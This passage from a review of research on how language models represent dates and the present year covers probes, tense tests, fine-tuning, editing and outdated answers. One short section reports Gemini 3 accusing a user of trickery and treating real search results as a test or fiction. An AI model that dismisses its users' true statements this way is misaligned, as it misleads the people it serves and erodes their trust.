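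They ran each item through Meta's Llama 2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and recorded the activations at the item's last token in every layer. At each layer this gives 4,096 numbers per item in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. The probe was a ridge regression, which finds the weights *W* that minimise

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

where *A* has one row of activations per item and *Y* contains the dates. The first term is the squared error of the predicted dates. The second penalises large weights, because a regression with thousands of them could otherwise memorise its examples.

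Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probe on items that it had not seen, using

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average date)

A probe that always guesses the average date scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. All of a creator's works were on the same side of the train-test split, so the probe couldn't date one Stephen King novel from the date of another it had trained on. The scores below come from a layer 60% of the way through each model.

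| Model | Probe | People | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | linear | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| | nonlinear | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.467 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | linear | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| | nonlinear | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.656 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | linear | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |
| | nonlinear | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.739 |

If the headlines are spread evenly over the eleven years, a score of 0.746 means a typical error of about 1.6 years, and 0.564 means about 2.1 years. The nonlinear probes were small neural networks with 256 hidden units, which could have detected dates stored in a more complicated form. They did hardly any better than the linear probes, and sometimes worse, so a weighted sum of the activations captures nearly all the date information that either kind of probe could detect.

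The fit improved through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the date, with a prompt such as "What was the release date of", made almost no difference, so the model seems to retrieve a rough date for a familiar name whether or not it is asked for one. Putting ten random tokens before the name, however, made the fit clearly worse.

### Whether the order of the years is in the model or in the probe

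Gurnee and Tegmark point out one way a good fit could mislead. Suppose the model has only unrelated yes-or-no features, such as "from the 1970s" and "from the 1980s". A regression could multiply each feature by the right year and add up the results. Its predictions would be good, but the order of the decades would come from the researchers' labels.

To test this, they removed a whole century of people, a decade of works or a year of headlines from the probe's training data, then tested it on the missing block. They measured the error for each item as the share of other items whose predicted dates were closer to that item's correct date than its own prediction was. Random predictions score 0.5, and lower is better. In the largest model, leaving out the block raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119 for people, from 0.105 to 0.122 for works and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. If the model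 had only unrelated features for each decade, the probe would have had no way to place the missing block. In a parallel experiment with the map coordinates of places, leaving out a country more than doubled the error, from 0.071 to 0.164.

The result for dates is good evidence against strictly separate features for each decade. It doesn't rule out overlapping features that together cover the missing block, such as one for music from the age of vinyl records and another for anything connected with the Cold War. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of features that ignores decade boundaries could also explain their results.

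They also checked whether the model uses the same direction for different kinds of item, by leaving out all items of one kind, such as books. The error stayed at 0.149 for people but rose from 0.159 to 0.271 for works and from 0.144 to 0.219 for headlines, which is still well below chance level. The probe still ordered the works well, which suggests that it mostly shifted the whole group earlier or later.

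### What a good fit establishes

A probe can fit well even if the model itself doesn't use the date, as Gurnee and Tegmark note. They looked for single neurons (individual units of the network) whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of works. They fixed its activation at a series of values while the model completed sentences of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". This could change the model's preferred decade for each of the three works they tried (a song, a film and a book).

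They also set individual time neurons to zero and looked for where in Wikipedia the model's predictions worsened most. For one neuron, this was mostly in sentences about pop singles of the early 1990s, just before the model had to predict a title. Both interventions indicate that the model uses something related to the date. But three works and a list of the ten worst-affected passages don't show how much the model relies on it in ordinary text.

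Even if the model used a date all the time, that would fit both a time-indexed world model and a dated-belief model. A probe could correctly date "Piltdown Man" to 1912 when the activations contain nothing about whether the skull was genuine.

### The dispute over the term "world model"

Gurnee and Tegmark present their results as evidence that language models learn something about the real world, not just a large collection of surface statistics. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, object that recovering a year from a name doesn't amount to a world model, which they define as an agent's ability to simulate internally how physical situations develop. They think this can't be tested directly in a program that neither perceives nor acts, so they tested how well models reason about time in short texts.

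In one of their tests, models read a passage and answered 224 pairs of yes-or-no questions about the order of two events. The questions in each pair were identical except that one used "before" and the other "after", so a consistent model would answer yes to one and no to the other. GPT-4, the best model tested, gave the same answer to both in 31% of pairs, or 27% when the prompt included worked examples. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had given Gurnee and Tegmark their best fits, gave the same answer to both in 92% of pairs without examples and 66% with them. In a separate test, models had to put the events of a text in order. GPT-4 got 61% of event pairs right, compared with 77% for a small model that other researchers had trained for the task.

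Llama 2 was inconsistent on 92% of the pairs, whereas random answers would be inconsistent on only half. This suggests that the model strongly preferred one of the two answer words, whatever it had worked out about the events. A version that Meta had trained further for conversation was inconsistent on 58% of the same pairs. The test also requires a model to work out an order from an unfamiliar passage, while the probe recovers dates of well-known things from the model's memory, and a model could easily do one without the other. Current models would presumably do much better on these questions than the models of 2023.

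Gurnee and Tegmark partly answer the objection. They write that representations of space and time "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right" but are basic ingredients of one. They "conjecture, but do not show" that these representations support a fuller model that the system uses for inference. This leaves little to dispute about simulation.

A time-indexed world model is a record of how things stood at each date. It need not simulate anything, so it requires less than Qiu and colleagues ask for, but it must contain more than a year for each name. A card index listing only people and their years of death would pass the probe test perfectly, but it would contain nothing about who governed Egypt or whether light needs a medium.

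### Three dates that are easy to confuse

A text's writing date is when its author wrote it, and its event date is the date it describes. A question can be about a third date, the question date. *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models* (2021) calls the writing date "creation time" and the event date "focus time", and argues that search engines need both to answer questions about time.

Years of death are event dates. Release dates also count as event dates here, because the model learned about "Bohemian Rhapsody" from texts written at any time since 1975. The headlines are ambiguous, because newspapers report most events within a day or so. A probe that recovers 2020 from the headline about the pilgrims could be responding to when the pilgrimage took place or to when a journalist wrote the headline, and it is hard to tell which using headlines from daily papers.

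The work on temporal attention heads in the previous section is about question dates, and so are two more recent studies of how models handle years in the prompt.

### How far apart the years are

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of two years on a scale from 0 to 1, for every pair of years between 1525 and 2524. That makes a million ratings per model. They then compared the ratings with three formulas for the distance between years *i* and *j*. One is the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers. Another counts how many digits one would have to change to turn one year into the other. The remaining formula measures each year from a reference year *R*, which they fixed at 2025. For two years on the same side of *R* it is

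*d*(*i*, *j*) = | log|*R* − *i*| − log|*R* − *j*| |

and for years on opposite sides the two logarithms are added. By this formula, the decade from 2005 to 2015 is about 14 times as long as the decade from 1815 to 1825.

Li and colleagues report that larger models follow the reference formula, and they compare this to human perception, in which differences shrink with distance. Their figures only partly support this. The reference formula fitted best for six of the 12 models, including GPT-4o (*R*² of 0.54, against 0.45 for plain logarithms) and the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 (0.63 against 0.54). For the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 it beat digit-counting by only 0.31 to 0.30, and for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash plain logarithms fitted better. When Li and colleagues replaced the word "year" with "number" in the prompt, plain logarithms fitted most models best, so the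 models generally treat a year as more than a four-digit number.

Li and colleagues also compared the same thousand years in three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarities between these lists also fitted the reference formula fairly well, with *R*² between 0.52 and 0.64. Years in the distant past and in the future crowded together, probably because people have written less that distinguishes one of those years from the next. Embedding models learn from text too, so they give only indirect evidence of what that text contains, but the explanation is plausible. If the models' spacing follows how much people have written about each decade, this part of their representation of time reflects the written record more than the passage of time.

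In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) more directly address whether an orderly representation of dates is useful to a model. They translated 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, then put the dates in each version into four formats, which gave 15,000 questions in all. For each model, they measured how badly its tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens) breaks up dates. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, cuts "2034" into four digits and the Hausa month "Oktoba" into three meaningless pieces. They also fitted linear probes to the activations and used *R*² to measure how well the days, months and years lay along a line.

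In English, the models with more orderly dates also answered more questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.75 in Chinese, 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. On date arithmetic, broken-up dates were more strongly correlated with lower accuracy in Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89) than in English (−0.17). A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models, which controlled for question difficulty and each model's general level, showed the same division between languages. In English, German and Chinese, the coefficient was 0.087 for orderly dates and a negligible 0.009 for broken-up dates. In Arabic and Hausa, the coefficient for broken-up dates was −0.126.

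Bhatia and colleagues conclude that tokenisation limits performance in languages with little training text and internal representation limits it in the others. They also concede that the evidence is correlational and that two languages are weak evidence for a claim about all languages with little text. Oddly, a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 averaged 17%, while a 4-billion-parameter version averaged 42%, so accuracy on this test probably depends partly on things unrelated to time, such as whether a model answers in the expected form. Still, the study links the quality of a date representation to performance, which a probe alone can't do. The next step would be to change the representation and see whether the answers improve.

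### Dating a text from its wording

Computer scientists were dating documents by their wording long before large language models existed. *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues* (2012) describes a method that counts how often each word occurs in texts from each period, then assigns a new document to the period with the most similar counts. One of its tests used short stories published between 1798 and 2008, which mention few historical people or events that would reveal the date.

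Function words, such as "the" and "of", can indicate when a text was written even though they have almost no content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. A simple classifier given only the rates of function words separated papers from before 2024 from later ones with an AUC of 0.864. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random later paper above a random earlier one, so guessing gives 0.5. The 300 most frequent content words did no better, at 0.857. When the papers were divided at 2014, a year with no particular change in academic prose, function words reached only 0.581. The change around 2024 coincides with the spread of chatbots as writing aids. A text's style can therefore reveal its date without revealing anything about the state of the world at that date, though style ordinarily changes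 little over a few years.

Raihan and Zampieri (2026), in *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models*, asked seven language models directly when passages had been written. For one of the paper's three collections, the models had to assign British texts to 1710–1780, 1780–1850 or 1850–1920, after seeing five solved examples. The scores below are F1 scores, which here combine the share of each period's passages that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that period. The baseline is a conventional classifier trained only on word frequencies in this collection.

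| Length of passage | Word-frequency classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 50 tokens | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| 100 tokens | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.35 |

With 100 tokens, the two commercial models clearly beat the baseline. The small Llama model did no better than random guessing, which would score about a third. After Raihan and Zampieri trained Llama further on passages with known dates, its score rose to 0.65. We can't tell from the score whether the extra training taught Llama to report something it already represented or to date texts from scratch.

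The commercial models may have scored highly because they recognised the books. The collection consists of public-domain books, and Raihan and Zampieri's example passage is the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. A model that recognises the novel can recall when Jane Austen published it, without any sense of how people wrote at the time. The publication date is an event date, like those in Gurnee and Tegmark's second collection. Raihan and Zampieri acknowledge that the models may have seen the test passages in training. Unpublished letters or newly digitised records would make a cleaner test.

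Dates inferred from wording are also imprecise. The benchmark *Chronologic* (2026), which measures how well language models can represent the past, includes a date predictor trained on 4,325 texts, mostly from 1700 to 2020. The predictor chooses among 36 ten-year periods, and its training penalised a miss by one period much less than a miss by ten. If it dates an imitation of 1880s prose to 1907, that means little unless one knows how it dates genuine prose from 1880. *Chronologic* therefore compares the predicted date for each passage with those for real passages of the same date and length.

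All these tests look at models' answers. The most direct evidence that a general-purpose model carries a writing date in its activations and uses it comes from *Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers divided English into Old, Middle, Early Modern and Modern, and Chinese into four comparable periods. For each older period, they averaged a model's activations over authentic texts and over the model's own imitations, then subtracted the corresponding averages for modern text. They added this difference to the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model while it predicted authentic texts not used in the averages. Its predictions were generally best when the added period matched the period of the text. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the researchers changed the activations and the predictions changed accordingly.

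But Old English is nearly a foreign language to a modern reader, and the added difference could be mostly spelling and grammar. An and colleagues tried to remove the part corresponding to style and checked whether the rest still stopped the model from mentioning people and things from later periods. In the Qwen model, the share of such mentions fell slightly on average, from 19.3% to 16.9%, but rose for the oldest period. In a Gemma 2 model, it generally rose. They conclude that in current models the representation of when a text was written is closely tied to its style.

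An and colleagues' four periods are also far too broad for most outdated claims. Physicists adopted and abandoned the ether within the single period labelled Modern English, and the prose of an 1880 textbook is fairly similar to that of a 1930 one. A useful experiment would vary the writing date and the event date separately, for example with accounts of the same Victorian experiment written in 1880, 1930 and 1990. If one probe tracked the year of the experiment and another tracked the year of the account, the model would have the information needed to distinguish a Victorian physicist's account from a later historian's. Gurnee and Tegmark's headlines wouldn't work for this test because their writing and event dates are nearly always the same.

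## Which year a model takes to be the present

The answer to "Who is the chancellor of Germany?" depends on the year, so a model that answers it has to take some year as the present. Unless the prompt gives the date, that year has to come from training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured which year models take as the present in two ways, through grammar and by asking directly. In finished chatbots the two measures usually agree to within about a year, but changing one often leaves the other unchanged.

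### The year implied by verb tense

Someone writing in 2023 would continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "will". The tense test gives a model the words "In [year] there" for every year in a range, such as 1950 to 2050, and compares the probabilities of past verbs with those of present and future verbs. The tense-implied current year is the earliest year *y* for which

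P(was, were | "In *y* there") < P(is, are, will | "In *y* there")

The test groups "is" and "are" with the future tense because "In 2025 there is" could continue with "an election scheduled". On average, the five verbs account for more than 90% of the probability of the next word, so the test leaves out very little.

Van Adrichem and colleagues ran it on 13 base models, which are models that have learned only to predict text and have not had the further training that makes a chatbot. The tense-implied year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. They compared this with a method that Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues published in 2024, which measures a model's perplexity on successive versions of the same Wikipedia articles and takes the month of the best-predicted version as the cutoff. Its average error was 2.71 years. Five of the 13 models show the pattern:

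| Model | Training cutoff | Perplexity estimate | Tense-implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| RedPajama, 7 billion | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

The perplexity method's estimates were only six months early for the models with a 2020 cutoff but three to five years early for the rest, probably because newer web collections still contain many old copies of the same pages. Adding a month to the tense prompt reduced the average error to nine months. Without the larger OLMo 2 model, which switched tense at January 2029, the average would be under five months.

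The test gave too early a year for eight models and too late a year for one. Early results are likely because the test picks the first year for which present and future verbs are the majority, and that year can be earlier than the cutoff. Suppose writers mention each year 100 times in the present or future tense by the time it ends, and 40 times in the past tense in each later year. A collection that stops at the end of 2023 would have 100 present or future mentions and 40 past mentions of 2022, 100 and 80 of 2021, and 100 and 120 of 2020. The test would give 2021, two years before the cutoff.

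Counts from real training text support this account. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the text it used to train its OLMo 2 models, first on a large general web collection and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted the verbs that follow the exact phrase "In [year] there" in samples of both collections. Under the same definition, the present year was 2020 in the first collection and 2024 in the second. Between the two training stages, the year the smaller model took to be the present moved from 2021 to 2023, and the larger model's moved from 2022 to 2024. A looser count, of years and verbs anywhere in the same sentence, gave 2017 for the first collection and 2023 for the second.

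The present year implied by a model's use of tense mostly reflects when people wrote the training text relative to the years they mentioned. This is information about authors, which a dated-belief model would contain as readily as a time-indexed world model would.

The models' factual answers gave a much poorer estimate of the present than their grammar did. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the base and fine-tuned versions of both OLMo 2 models for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the Summer Olympics, Nobel prizes and elections. The base models gave an answer that was still current at the 2023 cutoff for only 4% of prompts. For 81% they gave a real but older answer, as models also do when they name former office-holders. When a prompt named an event without its year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", all four models preferred the past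 tense, even though those games took place in 2026. The models therefore seem to rely on seeing the year to separate past from future, and don't seem to apply that boundary to everything they have learned about that year.

### What the model computes from a year

To see how a year determines the tense, van Adrichem and colleagues used a narrow form of activation patching on the larger OLMo 2 model. Their method, distributed alignment search, copies only the component of the activations along a single direction. If *h* is the list of activations in a run on "In 1850, there", *h*′ is the matching list from a run on "In 2600, there", and *v* is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

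*h* + ((*h*′ − *h*) · *v*) *v*

The replacement changes only one number in the model's representation of 1850. The search adjusts *v* until this change makes the model predict the verb that suits 2600. Such a direction existed at the last token of the year from layer 4 to layer 22, out of 32. Random directions produced the right tense in only 14% of cases, which is the share of pairs in which the tense didn't need to change. In a network with random weights, the search never succeeded.

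The direction was fairly specific to years. Copying the component from "In summary there" mostly failed. Copying it from a number in a sum, such as the 1741 in "4 - 3 + 1741 is", worked more than 90% of the time in some early layers but much less often in later ones. Apparently, the early layers treat any number that looks like a year as a year, and later layers take into account whether it is a date.

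Van Adrichem and colleagues compare this to recalling a fact, with the year as the subject and the tense as the answer. The direction encodes which side of the boundary the year in the prompt falls on. The experiment found no number for the boundary itself that could be set to 1995 to make the model treat 1995 as the present. The boundary may exist only as many learned associations between particular years and tenses.

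### The year a model states

A simpler method is to ask the model directly what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues did this with ten prompts and averaged each model's answers. They gave base models openings to complete, such as "Today, the year is", and asked fine-tuned models questions, such as "As of today, what is the year?" Fine-tuning here means supervised fine-tuning, which trains a base model on example conversations so that it answers as an assistant.

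| OLMo 2 model | Most frequent year in that stage's text | Stated year (± spread across prompts) | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, first stage | 2008 | 2016 ± 3.7 | 5.0% |
| 1 billion, second stage | 2010 | 2011 ± 15.0 | 6.1% |
| 7 billion, second stage | 2010 | 2016 ± 3.8 | 5.7% |
| 1 billion, fine-tuned | 2023 | 2023 ± 0.0 | 60.0% |
| 7 billion, fine-tuned | 2023 | 2023 ± 0.0 | 52.5% |

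Before fine-tuning, the answers were scattered and each had a low probability. This is reasonable under log loss because "Today, the year is" could open a document from any year, so a model that predicts documents should spread its probability over many years. The tense test gives a clearer answer because almost all writers in any recent year use the past tense when they mention 1960.

Fine-tuning could have settled the model's answer either by teaching it to answer questions consistently or by showing it many examples that mention 2023. To separate these effects, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on conversations after removing every example with a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. This model gave 2021 whenever it answered with a year, at an average probability of 19%. Learning to answer questions was therefore enough to make the answers agree, but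 not to make the model answer 2023. They also fine-tuned eight models on conversations with every year shifted by a fixed amount. The model trained with 200 years added gave the current year as 2223, and the other seven also gave the shifted year or one next to it.

They then looked for the parts of the larger model that produce the stated year, by setting the output of a few layers at a time to zero at a single token. In the tense test, the year token mattered most. With direct questions, the important tokens and layers depended on whether the prompt said "Current year:", "What is the date today?" or something else. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the two measures rely on different mechanisms. However, the tense prompt gives the model a year to process, while the direct question requires it to supply one, so the mechanisms would probably differ somewhat even in a model with a single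 representation of the present.

### Trying to move the present

A stronger test is to change the year a model gives as the current one and see whether the tense-implied year changes too. Chatbots often receive the date in a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 model with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model gave the new year correctly in 94.6% of trials. The tense-implied year matched the new year in only 1.7%, and always fell between 2019 and 2030. With 1988 in the prompt, the model would give 1988 as the current year but still favour "was" after "In 2000 there".

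Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the stated year just as easily. The tense-implied year matched the target in one of the eight models and came within three years of it in two others. For the targets 2029, 2041 and 2058, the tense-implied year moved forward to 2029, 2040 and 2050, but it failed to move forward for the target 2223, and it stayed at 2020 for the four targets before 2023. Moving the year forward may have been easier than moving it back because the new examples had to compete with many past-tense sentences about the 1990s and 2000s in the original training text, but with hardly any sentences about years like 2035.

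They also edited the model's parameters directly, using two methods. The first rewrote a single fact, the completion of "The current year is". The second rewrote many associations between years and tenses, using sentences beginning with phrases such as "During 1995 she". The first method changed the year the model stated, the second changed the year implied by its verb tenses, and each had almost no effect on the other year. The table gives the stated year followed by the tense-implied year for four of the eight targets.

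| Target year | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit to the stated year | Edit to the tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

A model with 1 billion parameters is very small, so van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the prompting test on larger and newer ones. Three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, stated the prompted year every time, but their tenses matched that year in 0.6%, 1.1% and 53.3% of trials, respectively. Google's Gemma 3 was more erratic. The 4-billion-parameter version shifted its tenses in 39.9% of trials but its stated year in only 23.1%, and the 27-billion version did worse on both measures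 than the 12-billion one.

Van Adrichem and colleagues take this as evidence that prompting fails at every size. Prompting is unreliable, but an exact-match rate of 53.3% is high when there are 351 possible years. The largest Qwen model is also far smaller than the leading commercial systems, which may well adjust their tenses to a stated date more often. The results for small models do show that a model can give the right year without using it elsewhere.

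### How recently a model trained on something

A model could also get a sense of what is recent from its own training, regardless of any dates in the text. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for this in *Fresh in Memory* by controlling the order in which a model learned about people. They took questions and answers about 16,000 historical figures, such as when each was born and what each did, and replaced every name with an invented alias so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. They divided the aliases into six groups and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on one group after another.

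After the sixth stage, the researchers gave the model a new question about each alias, such as "What does [alias] mean?", and averaged the activations for each group. Along a suitable direction, the six averages lay in the order of training. A linear probe could tell aliases in the first group from those in the sixth with more than 90% accuracy, including aliases that were not used to fit it. In a two-stage version, they fine-tuned the model further to report which stage an alias came from, and it did so with about 80% accuracy on new aliases.

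A group's position along the direction seems to depend more on when the model last trained on it than on when it first did. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained again on an earlier group, that group moved to the recent end. Training on one group for three times as long also moved it toward that end, so the signal partly reflects the amount of training. As far as they could measure, the signal was not just a matter of confidence or the size of the activations. It also persisted after another 30 passes over all six groups mixed together, when the probe's accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

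Training order is different from the order in which text was written. The six groups contained similar facts about similar people, and no group's facts were more recent than another's. The model was just trained on some groups later. Developers ordinarily shuffle their training text, so a physics textbook from 1880 may come after a recent news article. The two orders coincide only when developers add newer text late in training, as they often do to update a model. Even then, a trace of training order might not help much with facts that have changed. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put every alias in both of two stages, with different questions in each, a probe identified which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and it no longer worked after further mixed training. A change of chancellor is closer to this harder case, because the old and new names are attached to the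 same office.

A model's activations also reflect whether an event happened after its training cutoff. In 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues found that probes on activations could distinguish headlines from before and after the cutoff with 90% accuracy.

### A model that disputed the date

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that, without an internet connection, it rejected his statement that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. It accepted the date once it could search the web.

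Access to a search engine didn't entirely remove the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), an essay by a regular user of the model, gives examples from February 2026. When asked which language models were the most advanced, Gemini 3 Pro found pages about GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 but labelled them "fictional projections" in its displayed reasoning. When asked about the American vice president, it concluded in its reasoning that the search results were probably simulated and that someone was testing it. It cited the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable.

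These examples come from one user, and the displayed reasoning is a summary that may not reflect what the model computed. Still, the behaviour is roughly what one would expect from a model trained to predict text. In a collection that ends in 2024, every document that describes 2026 as the present is fiction, a forecast or a mistake. A model that has learned this pattern will classify real news from 2026 the same way unless later training teaches it that people will use it after its cutoff. A date in the prompt can't correct the error if the model treats the date as part of the story.

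Models also make a smaller error, in which they contradict the correct date within a single reply. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) describes asking chatbots in January 2026 whether 2027 was next year. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered no, gave the date correctly as 15 January 2026, and wrote in the same sentence that next year would be 2027. It then corrected itself, as did ChatGPT after making the same mistake. The initial "no" may have come from an association formed in training, when 2027 was at least two years away, with the models using the actual date only after writing it down.

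### One "now" or several

The evidence so far suggests that a language model has several versions of "now". The point where it switches from past to future tense comes from the original training text, while the year it outputs as the current one comes from fine-tuning or the prompt. The latest facts it can recall may point to an earlier year than either, and its activations also contain some information about what it was trained on last. In an ordinary chatbot, these often agree closely enough to look like one variable.

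This is a problem for the simplest version of both hypotheses, whose formulas use a single estimate of the date, P(*t* | *c*), for every prediction. If small models worked that way, "The current year is 1988" would have shifted the tenses they used along with the year they stated. Instead, different predictions seem to use different estimates of the date.

Models might still use a single estimate of when a text was written. A system prompt giving the year as 1988 may be poor evidence of that date, because hardly any real document from 1988 contains one. A model might therefore repeat the year without treating the text as old. A fairer test would put several pages of a real 1988 newspaper before "In 1995 there". If the model then predicted "will", the tenses would depend on an inferred writing date, and the failure would lie only in how models use an explicit statement of the year.

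A time-indexed world model could lack a single "now", just as a historical atlas can have an accurate map for every year without marking which one is current. When a question has no date, the model still has to answer for some year, and the year implied by its grammar, the year it states and the year of its most familiar facts may all differ. The lack of a single "now" also matters in experiments that tell a model the year is 1988. If the model replies that it is 1988, the instruction has changed its stated year, but the rest of its answers may still reflect 2023.

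## Former and current office-holders: old answers stored beside new ones

A model that names a former chancellor may never have learned who came next, or it may have learned both names and rank the older one higher. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that models have often learned newer answers than the ones they give. They built a test called TAQA from Wikipedia tables with year-by-year entries. It contains 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The average question has almost 16, so a typical answer was correct for about a year and a half.

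Zhao and colleagues scored each model's answers against the correct answers for every year. Llama 2 scored best for 2019, although its training text ran until September 2022. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the answer keys of static benchmarks go out of date, so a model can lose marks for an answer that is newer and correct. Scoring against every year avoids this problem.

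Zhao and colleagues then tried to change the year the model's answers came from. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 5,000 questions with answers for a single target year, and left all dates out of the prompts. To avoid teaching the model new facts, they sampled ten answers to each candidate question and kept the questions whose samples came closest to the right answer. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages. Training on answers for 2022 raised the F1 score for that year by up to 62%, and training on answers for 2010 made the score for 2010 up to 2.8 times as high.

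The model can't have learned the test answers from the fine-tuning, so it must already have had many of them for both years. The fine-tuning changed which year's answer it gave when the question named no year. The easiest year to target was 2019, and the model always did better on 2021 than on 2022, which its pretraining data covered only in part.

*When Facts Change* (2025) found a similar gap without any fine-tuning. The models it tested correctly answered 53% to 76% of multiple-choice questions about changing facts, but only 12% to 51% when they had to produce the answer themselves. In 32% to 45% of cases, a model produced an outdated answer and then picked the current one from a list. Some of those picks must have been lucky guesses, and recognising a name is easier than recalling it. But luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

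### One office, two questions

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) call it parametric temporal conflict when a model favours the older answer to a question with no date but the newer answer when the question includes a suitable date. "Parametric" means that both answers come from the model's parameters rather than from documents in the prompt.

For the German chancellorship, for example, Angela Merkel is the old answer and Olaf Scholz is the new one, with the change in December 2021. To qualify, a succession in Wikidata must be a direct handover with no vacancy, the office must have a single holder, and the predecessor must have served long enough to show up in the training text. Hossain and colleagues found 8,746 such successions between 2010 and 2024, among heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. A program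 made these checks, and nobody has yet verified the records by hand.

Each record produces two prompts. The plain one is "Who is the head of government of Germany?" and the dated one is "As of 2023, who was the head of government of Germany?" The model doesn't have to write anything. Hossain and colleagues calculate how probable it makes each name, and average over the name's tokens so that a long name isn't at a disadvantage. For a name *a* with *n* tokens after a prompt *x*, the score is

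*s*(*a*, *x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ln P(*a*ᵢ | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁)

With *q* for the plain prompt and *q*′ for the dated one, the record counts as a conflict if

*s*(old, *q*) > *s*(new, *q*) and *s*(new, *q*′) > *s*(old, *q*′)

The knowledge-recovery filter also requires *s*(new, *q*′) to be at least −3, or roughly a 5% probability per token. It removes offices whose newer holder the model doesn't seem to have learned, because an outdated answer about those offices just reflects missing knowledge.

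Suppose that after the plain prompt, a model gives Merkel an average per-token probability of 30% and Scholz 20%. After the dated prompt, Merkel drops to 14% and Scholz rises to 41%. The record passes the filter and counts as a conflict. If Scholz had been at only 2% and Merkel at 1% after the dated prompt, the ranking would still have reversed, but the record would have failed the filter.

### How often models show the conflict

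Hossain and colleagues tested four base models. Without a date, each favoured the older name in 53% to 54% of all records. That is close to chance, and the models were probably guessing for many obscure offices. The filter kept 28% of the records for the smallest model and 66% for the largest. Of the records it kept, 4% to 10% showed the conflict.

So most of the outdated preferences on this benchmark have other causes. Llama 3.1 favoured the older name in roughly 4,700 records, and 596 of these, about one in eight, passed the filter and met the definition. In the others, either the newer name was too improbable even with a date, or the older name remained more probable. For the smallest model, the share was about 2%. Hossain and colleagues also warn that these rates don't estimate how often a user would encounter the problem, because the benchmark consists of verified successions, not a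 sample of users' questions.

The conflicts were most common for heads of state, at 7% to 24% depending on the model. In the three larger models, they were also most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. A plausible reason is that these changes came late enough that most of the training text named the predecessor, but early enough that some of it named the successor. This would resemble the earlier example where 70 documents name A and 30 name B. However, Hossain and colleagues did not count documents.

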